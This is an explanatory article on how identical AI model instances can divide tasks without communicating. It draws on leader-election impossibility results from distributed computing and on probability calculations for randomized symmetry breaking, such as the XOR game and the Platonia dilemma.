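# How identical AI instances can divide work without communicating

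## What problem do identical instances face?

Developers often run several copies of one AI model side by side on the same job. The copies share a goal. They also share a way of deciding, so copies that start from the same information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when the job needs them to do different things. Take two copies of a language model that receive the same prompt. It lists two bugs in a program, A and B, along with a note that a second copy has the same text. Each copy must pick one bug to fix, and neither hears from the other before it picks. If both pick A, bug B stays broken and one copy's work goes to waste. The pair scores 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match:

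| | Second copy picks A | Second copy picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy picks A** | 0 | 1 |
| **First copy picks B** | 1 | 0 |

The words "first" and "second" are there for the reader. Neither copy has any way of knowing which of the two it is.

Machine-learning papers call this the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a minimal counterexample to two standard ways of training a team of agents, one of which gives every agent the same decision rule. The game has two perfect outcomes, A–B and B–A, and the copies have no way to settle which one to aim for, even though both are equally good and their interests don't conflict. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes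 necessary for coordination*, describe the larger version, with *n* agents and at least as many options, where the team scores only if all *n* choices are different.

A score of zero is harsh when one bug still gets fixed. *HyperMARL* (2024), a paper on teams of learning agents, uses a two-player version in which agents that make the same choice earn 0.5. The two outcomes in which the agents choose differently still earn a perfect score.

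In some real jobs, extra instances add almost nothing. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of its model Claude to write a compiler in a shared code base (also covered by InfoQ, February 2026). While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each copy could easily take a different one. Then the copies moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is one giant task. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 of them brought no benefit.

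An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own input and output. All instances of a model share its *policy*, the rule that maps what an agent sees to an action or to probabilities over actions. Two instances with the same policy and the same input are in a *symmetric situation*, because nothing distinguishes them. A *collision* happens when two or more instances choose the same option but should have chosen different ones. *Symmetry breaking* is any process by which agents that start out alike come to act differently.

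Patil and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let π be the policy and let *o*₁ and *o*₂ be what the two instances observe. If *o*₁ = *o*₂, then π(*o*₁) = π(*o*₂), so any difference in behaviour has to come from something other than the policy. More careful reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the reasoning is part of the policy. If an instance works out that its copy will probably take A, the bug at the top of the list, and so takes B instead, the copy will reason the same way and also take B.

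The two-bug game is a *divergence task*, which succeeds only if the instances choose different options. Suppose instead that the project accepts a fix only when two separately written patches for the same bug agree. The game is then a *convergence task*, which succeeds only if the instances choose the same option. The ones and zeros in the table swap, so a policy of always taking the bug at the top of the list now always succeeds instead of always failing.

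Researchers have built this reversal into their tests. *HyperMARL* pairs a "Specialisation" game with a "Synchronisation" game. In the second, an agent receives a reward of 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) when *k* of the *n* agents, including itself, choose the same action as it does. The reward is 1 when everyone agrees and 1/*n* when no other agent chooses that action. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on both demands. In its test environment, DivvyBench, some targets count only if exactly one instance selects them, and others count only if every instance selects them at the same step. One episode can contain both kinds. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting problem the "symmetry trap". Identical instances collide on the targets they should divide, and a method that separates them there also tends to separate them on the targets they should share. An instance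 therefore has to know which kind of task it faces before any method for breaking symmetry is worth using.

### How a language model arrives at a choice

The formula above implies that two instances in a symmetric situation have the same probability of taking each action, but they may still take different actions. This difference matters for a language model.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands. Picking a token from there takes two operations, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, is careful to keep apart: one shapes the probabilities and the other draws from them. If *z*ᵥ is the score of token *v*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, then the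 probability of that token is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say only two tokens are in play, "A" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 the model writes "A" with probability 0.73. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens this to 0.62, and lowering it to 0.5 sharpens it to 0.88. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "A" approaches 1 and the model simply takes the top-scoring token. The sampler then draws a token, adds it to the text, and the process starts again with the longer text.

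At temperature 0, two instances with the same prompt should both write "A". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that some variation in output persists even without sampling, so they can still differ in practice, but this variation is unreliable. At higher temperatures they may differ. How often they do depends on the probabilities, and temperature gives less control over those than the two-token example suggests. The choice of a bug usually comes at the end of a long stretch of text, and if a model reasons in writing, its reasoning may settle the choice well before it names the bug. A higher temperature can then change the wording without changing the choice. When asked for a random digit, one model in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) favoured 7 and 5 at a temperature of 0.2 and again at 2.0. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico also describes high-temperature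 output as more varied but more likely to be incoherent.

Users also can't always change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic rejects any value other than the default. The model still samples its output at random when users can't adjust the temperature.

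Sampling can make identical instances give different answers only if their random draws differ. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) treats each new token as a function of the token probabilities and a noise value. Each run usually gets its own noise values, so identical copies can answer the same prompt differently. But a developer can also start both runs from the same random seed, which fixes the whole sequence of noise values. Given the same prompt, the two instances then have the same probabilities and the same noise for the first token, so they write the same token. Their text is still identical at that point, so the same thing happens with every later token, and their outputs match word for word at any temperature.

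Corvelo Benz and colleagues wanted fairer comparisons between models, and shared noise is useful for that. In the two-bug game, it makes the instances fail every time because they always choose the same bug. An instance that picks A 60% of the time still does so with shared noise, but whenever it picks A, so does the other. Someone who tested only one instance would see normal randomness and have no warning that the pair will always collide.

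### What can make two instances differ

An instance's output depends on its policy, its input and its random draws. Patil and colleagues similarly call two agents homogeneous if the same input and the same random bits always lead them to the same output. Identical instances share a policy by assumption, so their outputs can differ only through their random draws or their inputs. The inputs can differ in a label attached to each instance or in what each instance observes of its task.

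*Private randomness* means random draws that each instance makes separately and independently of the other's. Instances can get it by sampling at a temperature above zero, or from a tool that returns random numbers if each instance makes its own call. *Shared randomness* is one draw that every instance sees, and it cannot make the instances choose differently on its own. If a public coin comes up heads and the policy is "heads means A", both instances take A.

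An *identifier* is a label, such as a number or a role name, that differs from one instance to the next. In the two-bug game, a prompt line such as "you are instance 1" or "you are instance 2" is enough, as long as the policy also connects the number to a bug. The label need not contain any information about the bugs. Yuan and colleagues used prompts that were identical except for one line naming the role, Leader or Follower. However, a person or program has to assign the labels, and that breaks the symmetry in advance.

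A *difference in observation* can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If one prompt lists the bugs as A, B and the other as B, A, two instances that each take the first bug listed will take different bugs. Such accidents can help or hurt. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one of two instances, a simple prompting method's success rate rose from 41% to 95% on targets the instances were meant to divide, and fell from 97% to zero on targets they were meant to share.

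Carlini solved the kernel problem this way. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the compiler that the Claude instances were writing. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the remaining files. This let the instances work in parallel again, finding different bugs in different files. The randomness came from the test program, not the model, and it made the instances see different things.

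None of these differences has to exist at the start, because a shared object can create one later. Carlini's instances claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, the version-control system git accepted one claim and forced the other instance to choose again. Their situations may have been symmetric until then, but afterwards one has a claim and the other has a refusal, so their inputs differ. A small accident of timing usually decides which instance gets the claim, and the shared object turns that accident into a lasting difference in what they observe. This relaxes the condition that the instances cannot communicate, since a file that one instance writes and another reads is a kind of communication channel.

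### Why the instances cannot simply talk

The ban on messages reflects how these systems behave unless someone builds a way for instances to communicate. A program reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes that interface as stateless by default, meaning the developer sends the full conversation with every request. Two requests sent at the same moment therefore have no connection, and each instance receives only the text in its own request.

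Running attempts in parallel is also common. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let an agent write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results, for example to review hundreds of documents. In that case, the program can avoid the problem by giving each agent different documents. The problem arises when several agents get the same open-ended instruction, such as to find and fix a bug, and their results are combined only after the work is done.

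Teams of robots or vehicles may have a communication channel that is of little use. Yuan and colleagues note that communication takes resources such as wireless bandwidth, and that it can be unreliable or forbidden by policy. Dividing the work in advance would avoid the need to communicate, but they point out that the right division changes with the scene while the agents are working.

Communication alone would not fully solve the problem. Two instances in a symmetric situation that make no random draws will send the same message at the same time, so neither will learn anything it could not have predicted. Patil and colleagues recount that Dana Angluin proved a general form of this in 1980. In an anonymous network, where connected processes run the same program and have no identifiers, no deterministic method is guaranteed to break the symmetry.

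## Why can identical deterministic processes not elect a leader?

Angluin's result concerns *leader election*, which means ending with exactly one process marked as leader and all others marked as not leader. A process here is a running program that exchanges messages with its neighbours in a network. The two-bug game is a small version of this problem. If two instances could elect a leader, the leader could take bug A and the other could take bug B. Conversely, if they could always take different bugs, whichever took A could count as the leader. The two problems are also equivalent for larger groups. A leader can count the processes and give each one its own identifier, as Boldi, Shammah and colleagues point out in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, and processes with identifiers can elect the one with the smallest. So a proof that no leader can be elected also rules out any method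 that always gives every process a different task.

Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, asked how much each process must know about itself, the other processes and the network for the group to do anything useful. Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, treats that question as the start of the field. Angluin found that on some anonymous networks, no deterministic program is guaranteed to elect a leader. A deterministic program makes no random choices, so it always does the same thing when it is in the same state and receives the same messages.

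### A ring of three

The impossibility is easiest to prove for a ring, where each process is linked to two neighbours. *Leader Election*, a chapter of university lecture notes, proves it in a few lines. The ring is synchronous, which means that time runs in rounds. In each round, every process sends its messages, receives its neighbours' messages and computes a new state (everything in its memory). Suppose also that all the processes agree on which way is left, which can only help them.

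Let a process in state *s* send the message *a*(*s*) to its left neighbour and *b*(*s*) to its right neighbour. Its next state is *f*(*s*, *x*, *y*), where *x* is the message from the left and *y* is the message from the right. All processes run the same program, so they have the same *a*, *b* and *f*. We claim that they are all in the same state after every round.

They all start in one state, *s*₀, so the claim holds before the first round. Now suppose it holds after round *k*, when every process is in state *s*ₖ. In the next round each process receives *b*(*s*ₖ) from its left neighbour and *a*(*s*ₖ) from its right neighbour. Every process therefore moves to

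$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k,\; b(s_k),\; a(s_k))$$

and they are all in the same state again. By induction this is true after every round. If one process ever enters the state that marks it as leader, all the others enter it in the same round. Aspnes's lecture notes, *Leader election*, put it this way: "they all put on the crown at the same time". A ring of *n* processes ends up with *n* leaders or none.

This defeats a reasonable-looking program on a ring of three processes. The program is meant to send a count around the ring and elect the process where the count arrives back at 3. Each process starts with the number 0. In every round, it sends its number to the right, then replaces it with one more than the number it receives from the left. A process whose number reaches 3 declares itself leader.

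| | Process P | Process Q | Process R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **After round 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **After round 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **After round 3** | 3, leader | 3, leader | 3, leader |

This would work if only one process started a count, but all three do. Adding a rule that a leader withdraws if it detects another leader would leave no leader, because each of the three would detect the other two and withdraw.

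Knowing the size of the ring doesn't help the processes, because the program in the proof already uses it. The proof also doesn't limit how many messages the processes send, how long the messages are or how much computing *f* takes. Even if each process sent its entire history to its neighbours in every round, they would only receive a copy of what they already have.

Identical processes can still solve many problems. In *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*, Attiya, Snir and Warmuth gave each process on a ring of known size an input of 0 or 1. By passing the inputs along, every process can find their sum or check whether they are all 1. If the processes agree on left and right, they can compute exactly those functions whose value stays the same when the inputs rotate around the ring. Every process finishes with the same answer in all these cases, so they are convergence tasks rather than divergence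 tasks.

### Networks that cover smaller ones

The induction doesn't depend on the ring shape. It works whenever the processes fall into groups whose members start in the same state and have matching neighbours. More links don't necessarily help. Boldi and colleagues show that a network of two or more processes, each linked directly to every other, cannot elect a leader in synchronous rounds.

A group of matching processes also need not include every process. Godard, Métivier and Tel (2010), in *Termination Detection of Local Computations*, use a ring of six processes whose starting states are, in order, a, b, c, a, b, c. The three states differ, but both a's have a b on one side and a c on the other, and the two b's and the two c's match in the same way. Each process on this ring has the same surroundings as the process with its letter on a ring of only three processes, a, b and c.

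Mathematicians call this relation a *covering*. A network G covers a network H if some map sends the processes of G onto those of H and matches each process's neighbours one-to-one with the neighbours of its counterpart. Each process must also start in the same state as its counterpart.

Suppose someone has a deterministic program that elects a leader on the six-ring, and runs it on the three-ring without changing anything, including any 6 that appears in it. In the first round, both a's on the six-ring do what the single a does on the three-ring, and the same is true of the b's and c's. Each process therefore receives the same messages as its counterpart, so they also act alike in the next round and every round after that. If c becomes leader on the three-ring, both c's become leader on the six-ring. The six-ring therefore always has twice as many leaders as the three-ring. Twice a whole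 number is never 1, so the program cannot elect a single leader on the six-ring. The processes can use their letters to narrow the candidates to two, but they cannot choose between those two.

*Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (Casteigts, Métivier and Robson, 2021) traces the general form of this argument to Angluin, who proved that whatever a program does on the smaller network can also happen on the larger one. In a connected covering, each process of the smaller network has the same number of counterparts, *q*, in the larger one. The number of leaders in the larger network is therefore a multiple of *q*, so an election can succeed only if *q* is 1.

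The smallest case is two processes joined by one link, which is also the closest to two instances with a chat channel. According to Casteigts and colleagues, this network covers a single process with a link back to itself. Each of the two processes receives exactly what it would receive if its own messages came back to it. A ring of any size also covers a single process, one whose right-hand link leads around to its own left side.

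### Why some versions spare rings of prime size

Sources differ on which rings Angluin's theorem covers. *Leader Election* states that the theorem rules out election on all rings. According to Boldi and colleagues, it implies that election is impossible on rings of composite length, where the number of processes is a product of two smaller numbers, as 6 is. Their version does not rule out election on a ring of five. Both statements are correct, under different assumptions about what a process can do in one step.

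The broad version holds for synchronous rounds and also when message delays are unpredictable. Even with unpredictable delays, messages might arrive in a pattern that keeps all the processes in step, and a program that must always succeed has to succeed in that case too. Chalopin and Métivier, in *A Bridge between the Asynchronous Message Passing Model and Local Computations*, use this argument to show that two processes communicating by such messages cannot elect a leader deterministically, and neither can processes in a ring of any size, even if they know the size.

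The narrower version assumes that only one process acts at a time, and that in a single step it reads its neighbours' current states and updates its own. Two linked processes can then elect a leader if each takes the label A when its neighbour has no label yet, and B when it has one. Whichever process acts first becomes A, and the other becomes B. Boldi and colleagues say that the scheduler has already broken the symmetry by picking one process to run. Similarly, the basic step in Angluin's own model was an interaction between two neighbours, and Casteigts and colleagues note that the interaction itself made the two different.

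The ring of six still can't elect a leader when its processes run one at a time. The processes, numbered 1 to 6, all start in the same state. The scheduler first runs process 1, then process 4 on the opposite side. Process 4 reads the states of 3 and 5, which haven't changed, so it makes the same update as process 1. The scheduler then runs 2 and 5, followed by 3 and 6. Opposite processes are then in the same state again, and the scheduler can repeat this for ever.

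On a ring of five, the scheduler has no such pattern. Burns and Pachl showed that rings of prime size can work without a distinguished process, and *A Space Optimal, Deterministic, Self-Stabilizing, Leader Election Algorithm for Unidirectional Rings*, by Fich and Johnen, builds on their method. Each process that currently counts as a leader measures its distance from the previous leader and resigns if the previous leader's own distance is larger. This gets stuck only if all the distances are equal. If *k* leaders on a ring of *n* processes all have the same distance *g*, then *kg* = *n*, so when *n* is 5, *k* must be 1 or 5. One leader is the goal. If there are five, every leader is right next to another, and the first to act detects this and resigns. If *n* is 6, there can be two leaders three places apart, and neither resigns because their distances are equal.

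The processes need to know the size of the ring. Godard and colleagues show that without it, no single program can elect a leader on every ring of prime size, even with the strong form of one-at-a-time step they assume. A long enough ring contains several stretches that are indistinguishable from a short ring until the short ring's election would be over, so each stretch can produce its own leader.

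The broad version of the impossibility result applies to identical instances that send each other messages at the same moment, so having a prime number of instances rather than a composite number does not help them elect a leader.

### Networks that can elect a leader

Some networks have a shape asymmetric enough for identical deterministic processes to elect a leader. In a star, one central process is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it. If there are at least two outer processes, the rule "become leader if you have more than one link" immediately elects the central process. With only one outer process, the star is the two-process network again.

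Determining which networks allow a leader to be elected requires knowing what a process can learn about its position. Yamashita and Kameda made this precise with the idea of a *view*. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, define the view of a process as an infinite tree with that process at the root. The next level holds its neighbours, the level after that holds the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Each process distinguishes its links by number, and the tree records the numbers at both ends of every link. Boldi and colleagues say the tree represents "everything processor *p* can learn from interaction with its neighbours".

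In the star, the central process's view branches immediately, while an outer process's view has a single branch at the top. On a ring where all processes start alike and number their links in the same direction, all the views are identical. On the ring of six processes with letters, there are three different views, each shared by two processes.

A view is infinite, but the processes need only a finite part of it. Kranakis cites a result by Norris that if two views in a network of *N* processes agree down to depth *N* − 1, they agree at every depth. So after *N* − 1 rounds of telling each other what they have seen so far, the processes have all the information they can get from the network.

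If links run both ways and each process numbers its own links, every view belongs to the same number of processes. If that number is one, the processes can list the views in a fixed order and elect the process whose view comes first. Otherwise, every process shares its view with at least one other, and no election is possible. Boldi and colleagues also show that processes that know *N* can find out which case they are in, using an algorithm that either elects a leader or ends with every process reporting that election is impossible.

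Processes can sometimes elect a leader even when some of them look interchangeable. Suppose a network has a group of two processes and a group of three, with every member of each group linked to every member of the other. Processes within a group look interchangeable, but the two groups have different numbers of links per process, so only members of the same group could share a view. Each view must be shared by the same number of processes, and that number must divide both 2 and 3, so it can only be 1. The processes can therefore always elect a leader, however they number their links. *Leader Election* lists this kind of network among those that cannot elect a leader, which is right if the two group sizes have a common factor or if processes cannot tell their links apart. Boldi and colleagues also found a network that cannot elect a leader even though one process has a unique position, because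 no process can detect that position from its own view.

Casteigts and colleagues describe a method that always produces either one leader or two neighbouring joint leaders in a tree, which is a network without loops. Each process waits until it has received messages from all but one of its neighbours, then sends a message to the remaining one. The processes at the tips can send straight away, and the messages move inwards. If one process receives messages from all its neighbours before it has sent anything, it becomes leader. If two neighbours' messages cross, they become joint leaders. On a line of four processes, the middle two become joint leaders. If the line looks the same from both ends, they face the same problem as two identical processes joined by one link. According to Aspnes's notes, a shared sense of left and right would solve it, because each process could then identify itself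 by its distance from the left end.

### When several processes share a label

Unique identifiers make election easy, but labels can help even when some of them repeat. *Leader Election in Asymmetric Labeled Unidirectional Rings* (Altisen, Datta and colleagues) studies rings in which messages travel one way and several processes may have the same label. Such a ring is symmetric if some rotation short of a full turn leaves its labels in the same order. The ring a, b, c, a, b, c is symmetric because moving each label three places gives the same pattern, while the ring 1, 2, 2 is asymmetric because only a full turn does.

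To elect a leader on that smaller ring, each process passes along the labels it receives and records them in order, starting with its own. The three processes record (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and then each sequence repeats. The sequences all differ even though two processes have the same label, so the process whose sequence comes first in dictionary order, (1, 2, 2), becomes leader.

Altisen and colleagues don't give the processes the size of the ring, which makes it hard to determine when a process should stop recording. They do give the processes a limit *k* on how often any label occurs in the ring. A process keeps recording until some label has appeared 2*k* + 1 times. One trip around the ring contains at most *k* copies of a label, so by then the record covers more than two full trips, and the process can work out the repeating pattern and its length. With *k* = 2, the process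 labelled 1 can stop after eight labels: 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2.

Without that limit, no program works for all such rings, even if one process has a label that no other process has. To prove this, Altisen and colleagues take a short ring on which a given program succeeds, repeat its labels many times in a longer ring, and add one new label at the end. Far from the new label, two processes with the same surroundings both do what the winner did on the short ring, and both become leader before any information about the new label reaches them.

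The number of different labels can also be enough to guarantee a leader. Altisen and colleagues cite a result by Delporte and co-authors on rings where messages travel both ways and the processes need not know when the election is over. In these rings, a leader is guaranteed exactly when the number of different labels is greater than the largest proper divisor of *n*. For six processes that divisor is 3, so it takes at least four different labels to guarantee a leader in every arrangement. Three labels could be arranged as a, b, c, a, b, c.

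### What the proof means for language models

The proof applies to AI instances if each instance is a process and the text in its context is its state. If two instances have the same prompt and always write the highest-scoring token, and the arithmetic is exact, their texts stay identical. The same is true if they sample with a shared random seed. The induction is the same as for the ring, but over tokens instead of rounds.

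Identical instances can stay deadlocked even when they can send each other messages. Suppose both send "I'll take A, you take B" at the same moment. Each receives a proposal that conflicts with its own, so both reply, "Fine, you take A." Now both are about to take B. This can repeat until the token budget runs out.

A more capable model would do no better, because the function *f* includes all of a process's reasoning and the proof holds for every *f*. Even if the model recalled Angluin's theorem, its copy would recall it at the same token, so the two would still be in identical states.

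More freedom to explore doesn't change this either. Dereniowski and Pelc consider identical agents that walk through a network and exchange everything they know when they meet. If two agents have the same view, including where the other agents started, then every agent has a twin with the same view. If all the agents move at the same speed, twins have identical memories after every step, so any agent that elects itself has a twin that does too.

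Real systems often break the proof's assumptions, sometimes by accident. Most sample their output, and random draws can make two identical instances behave differently, although according to Aspnes's notes, no fixed number of rounds can then guarantee a single leader. Many also have a controlling program that hands out the work. This program is the centre of a star network, so the instances around it don't need to elect a leader.

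Developers also often make instances take turns in a conversation, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, even at temperature zero. The instance that speaks first writes "I'll take A", and the second reads that before it answers. Their texts now differ, as with the two processes that labelled themselves A and B. The software broke the symmetry when it decided which instance would speak first.

Irregular timing can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Boldi and colleagues remark that if processes run at random speeds, two events have zero probability of happening at exactly the same time. In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, Blanchard and Guerraoui note that Angluin's theorem always demands some source of asymmetry, and argue that much weaker assumptions are enough if time is taken into account. An algorithm by Mazurkiewicz can also benefit from lucky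 timing. Its processes choose provisional numbers and change them when they discover another process with a better claim to the same number. Casteigts and colleagues explain that on a symmetric network the final numbers may all be different or may include duplicates, depending on the order in which messages arrive.

Timing can only help, though, if it changes what an instance reads. Two requests may reach a model provider a few milliseconds apart, but if neither instance reads a clock or receives a message from the other, the delay doesn't change their input. Under deterministic decoding, both still pick the same bug.

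## How well does one independent random choice work?

If each instance makes its own random draw, two identical instances can end up fixing different bugs. Suppose each takes A with probability *p* and B otherwise. They succeed if one takes A and the other takes B, which can happen in two ways, so the probability of success is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The probability of success is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. It falls to 0.48 if the instances lean 60–40 towards A, and to 0.18 if they lean 90–10. A fair coin raises the pair's expected score from zero to one half, and no other shared policy does better if the instances choose once, at the same time, and never see a result. Further rounds can improve on this, but the calculations below assume only one.

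### The chance that every choice is different

Now let *N* instances each choose one of *K* options, with *K* at least as large as *N*. All of them draw independently from the same distribution, which gives option *k* the probability *p*ₖ. A particular set of *N* different options can go to the instances in *N*! different orders, and each order has a probability equal to the product of the options' probabilities. The chance that all the choices differ is therefore

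$$P_{\text{differ}} = N! \sum_{k_1 < \dots < k_N} p_{k_1} p_{k_2} \cdots p_{k_N}$$

The uniform distribution is best because evening out unequal probabilities never lowers the sum. Suppose two options have unequal probabilities *a* and *b*, and both are replaced with their average. The terms that contain neither option stay the same. The terms that contain just one of them depend, taken together, only on *a* + *b*, which hasn't changed. The terms that contain both depend on the product *ab*, which grows when two numbers with a fixed total move closer together.

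Under the uniform distribution, we can count the instances one at a time. The first has nothing to collide with. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on, which gives

$$\max P_{\text{differ}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right)$$

This is Proposition 4.1 of Yuan and colleagues, who prove it with Maclaurin's inequality, a standard result about sums of products like the one above. The limit depends only on *N* and *K*, so it holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the instances draw independently from the same distribution. It is always below 1, so private randomness can't guarantee success at a divergence task in a single step. A convergence task has no such limit, since a fixed choice always succeeds. The uniform distribution is the worst policy for convergence, and with eight options,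 two instances using it agree only one time in eight.

In the DivvyBench experiments, two instances have to divide eight targets between them. Their best chance of choosing differently in the first step is 7/8. Each successful step removes two targets, so the instances next choose among six, then four, then two. The chance of clearing everything in the minimum of four steps is at most

$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{105}{384} \approx 0.27$$

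The last step is the two-bug game again, and it lowers the chance of success the most. The benchmark allows ten steps, so a collision doesn't end an episode. The figure of 0.27 also assumes that the instances draw from the same distribution at every step. After a successful first step, the two instances have taken different targets, and a policy that used this record could treat them differently from then on.

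The chance that all the choices differ falls quickly as the group grows. For ten instances that draw uniformly, it depends on the number of options as follows:

| Number of options | Chance that all ten choices differ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

Ten instances form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 1/*K* chance of colliding. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. To keep the chance of any collision at about 1%, ten instances need roughly 4,500 options and a hundred need nearly 500,000, and few jobs have that many equally good tasks.

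These are also best cases, because they assume that each target is equally likely to be chosen, and language models may not choose that evenly. If two instances each give the same one of eight targets a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, their chance of choosing differently falls from 0.88 to 0.71.

### The chance that exactly one volunteers

Some jobs need one instance to act while all the others hold back, for example to restart a server that they share. If each of *n* instances volunteers with probability *p*, any one of them is the only volunteer with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the chance of exactly one volunteer is

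$$P_{\text{one}} = np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The derivative with respect to *p* is *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*). It is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative above that, so the best policy is to volunteer with probability 1/*n*. This makes the expected number of volunteers exactly one. The chance of success is then

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

For two instances this is 0.5, for three it is 0.44, and for ten it is 0.39. As the number of instances grows, it falls towards 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

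The example comes from the Platonia dilemma, a thought experiment that Hofstadter introduced in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). A trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering them a chance to win a billion dollars. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets the billion, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The participants don't know who the others are, and Platonia will withdraw the offer if anyone tries to find out. The winner must also agree never to share the prize with another participant.

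If all twenty participants reason alike and reach a definite answer, they lose, because either twenty telegrams arrive or none do. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The chance that somebody wins is about 37.7%, and each participant's own chance is just under 2%. They fail when nobody sends a telegram, which happens 36% of the time, or when two or more arrive, which happens 26% of the time.

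Hofstadter reports that many people object to this because someone with a bad roll can't win by staying silent, and so might as well send the telegram. But a person who does that never adopted the policy of following the die. If everyone reasons this way after a bad roll, all twenty send telegrams and the die makes no difference. Hofstadter suggests imagining a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once, with no chance to reconsider. AI instances share a goal, so they don't have the same temptation to grab a prize, but an instance that rolls a die and then reconsiders whether to volunteer could defeat the purpose of the roll in the same way. Whether copies should randomize at all is a question for decision theory.

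Computer scientists know the same procedure as a simple form of leader election. Kutten, Pandurangan and colleagues (2012), in *Sublinear Bounds for Randomized Leader Election*, consider a network in which each of *n* processes has a link to every other. If each process makes itself leader with probability 1/*n* and then stops, exactly one leader results with probability close to 1/*e*, without any messages. They proved that, for large *n*, any method that succeeds with probability 1/*e* plus some fixed amount, however small, must send a number of messages that grows at least as fast as √*n*. With fewer messages, the processes that start sending messages probably never influence one another, even indirectly, so each has a separate chance of producing a leader, just as when no messages are sent.

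The result still holds if every process has a unique identifier, as long as an adversary picks the identifiers. The processes could have made such identifiers themselves by each drawing a random number between 1 and *n*⁴, a range so large that the numbers are very likely to be all different. But a process that draws 6,204 can't determine whether another process drew a lower number, so it can't determine whether to lead.

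If the processes can send messages, they can compare their numbers, and not every pair needs to communicate. In an algorithm by Kutten and colleagues, a few processes become candidates at random. Each candidate draws a random rank and sends it to about 2√(*n* log *n*) randomly chosen referees. Each referee replies only to the highest-ranked candidate that contacted it, and a candidate becomes leader if all its referees reply to it. Any two candidates very probably share a referee, so for large *n* the method almost always produces exactly one leader.

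### How much of the work gets done

When ten instances choose uniformly among ten tasks, they all differ only about once in 2,800 attempts. That sounds hopeless, but most of the work still gets done. A given task goes undone only if every instance misses it, and each instance misses it with probability 1 − 1/*K*. The expected share of tasks that at least one instance takes is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}$$

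If ten instances each pick one of ten tasks at random, the expected share of tasks that get done is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As the numbers of instances and tasks grow together, the share falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, but never below it. A thousand instances with a thousand tasks therefore do nearly as well as ten with ten, although their chance of avoiding every collision is practically zero. One collision prevents a perfect division of the work, but it leaves only one more task undone.

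A developer can also reduce the loss by changing the number of instances or tasks. Twenty instances cover 88% of ten tasks on average, and thirty cover 96%. Ten instances choosing among a hundred tasks take about 9.6 different ones, so very little effort is wasted.

Tasks often differ in value, and then a uniform draw is no longer the best policy. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, study *k* players who each pick one site, with animals choosing among patches of food as the motivating case. If site *x* has value *f*(*x*) and each player picks it with probability *p*(*x*), the expected total value of the sites that somebody visits is

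$$\sum_x f(x)\left(1-(1-p(x))^k\right)$$

With perfect coordination, the *k* players would take the *k* most valuable sites. Collet and Korman show that the best shared policy always achieves more than 1 − 1/*e* of that value. This is because choosing uniformly among the top *k* sites already exceeds that bound, and the best policy does at least as well.

In the two-bug game, suppose that fixing A is worth 1 and fixing B is worth 0.5. Two instances that always choose A score 1. If each instance flips a fair coin, they score 1.125 on average. The best policy is for each to choose A with probability 2/3, which raises the average to 1.167. They would score 1.5 if they always chose different bugs.

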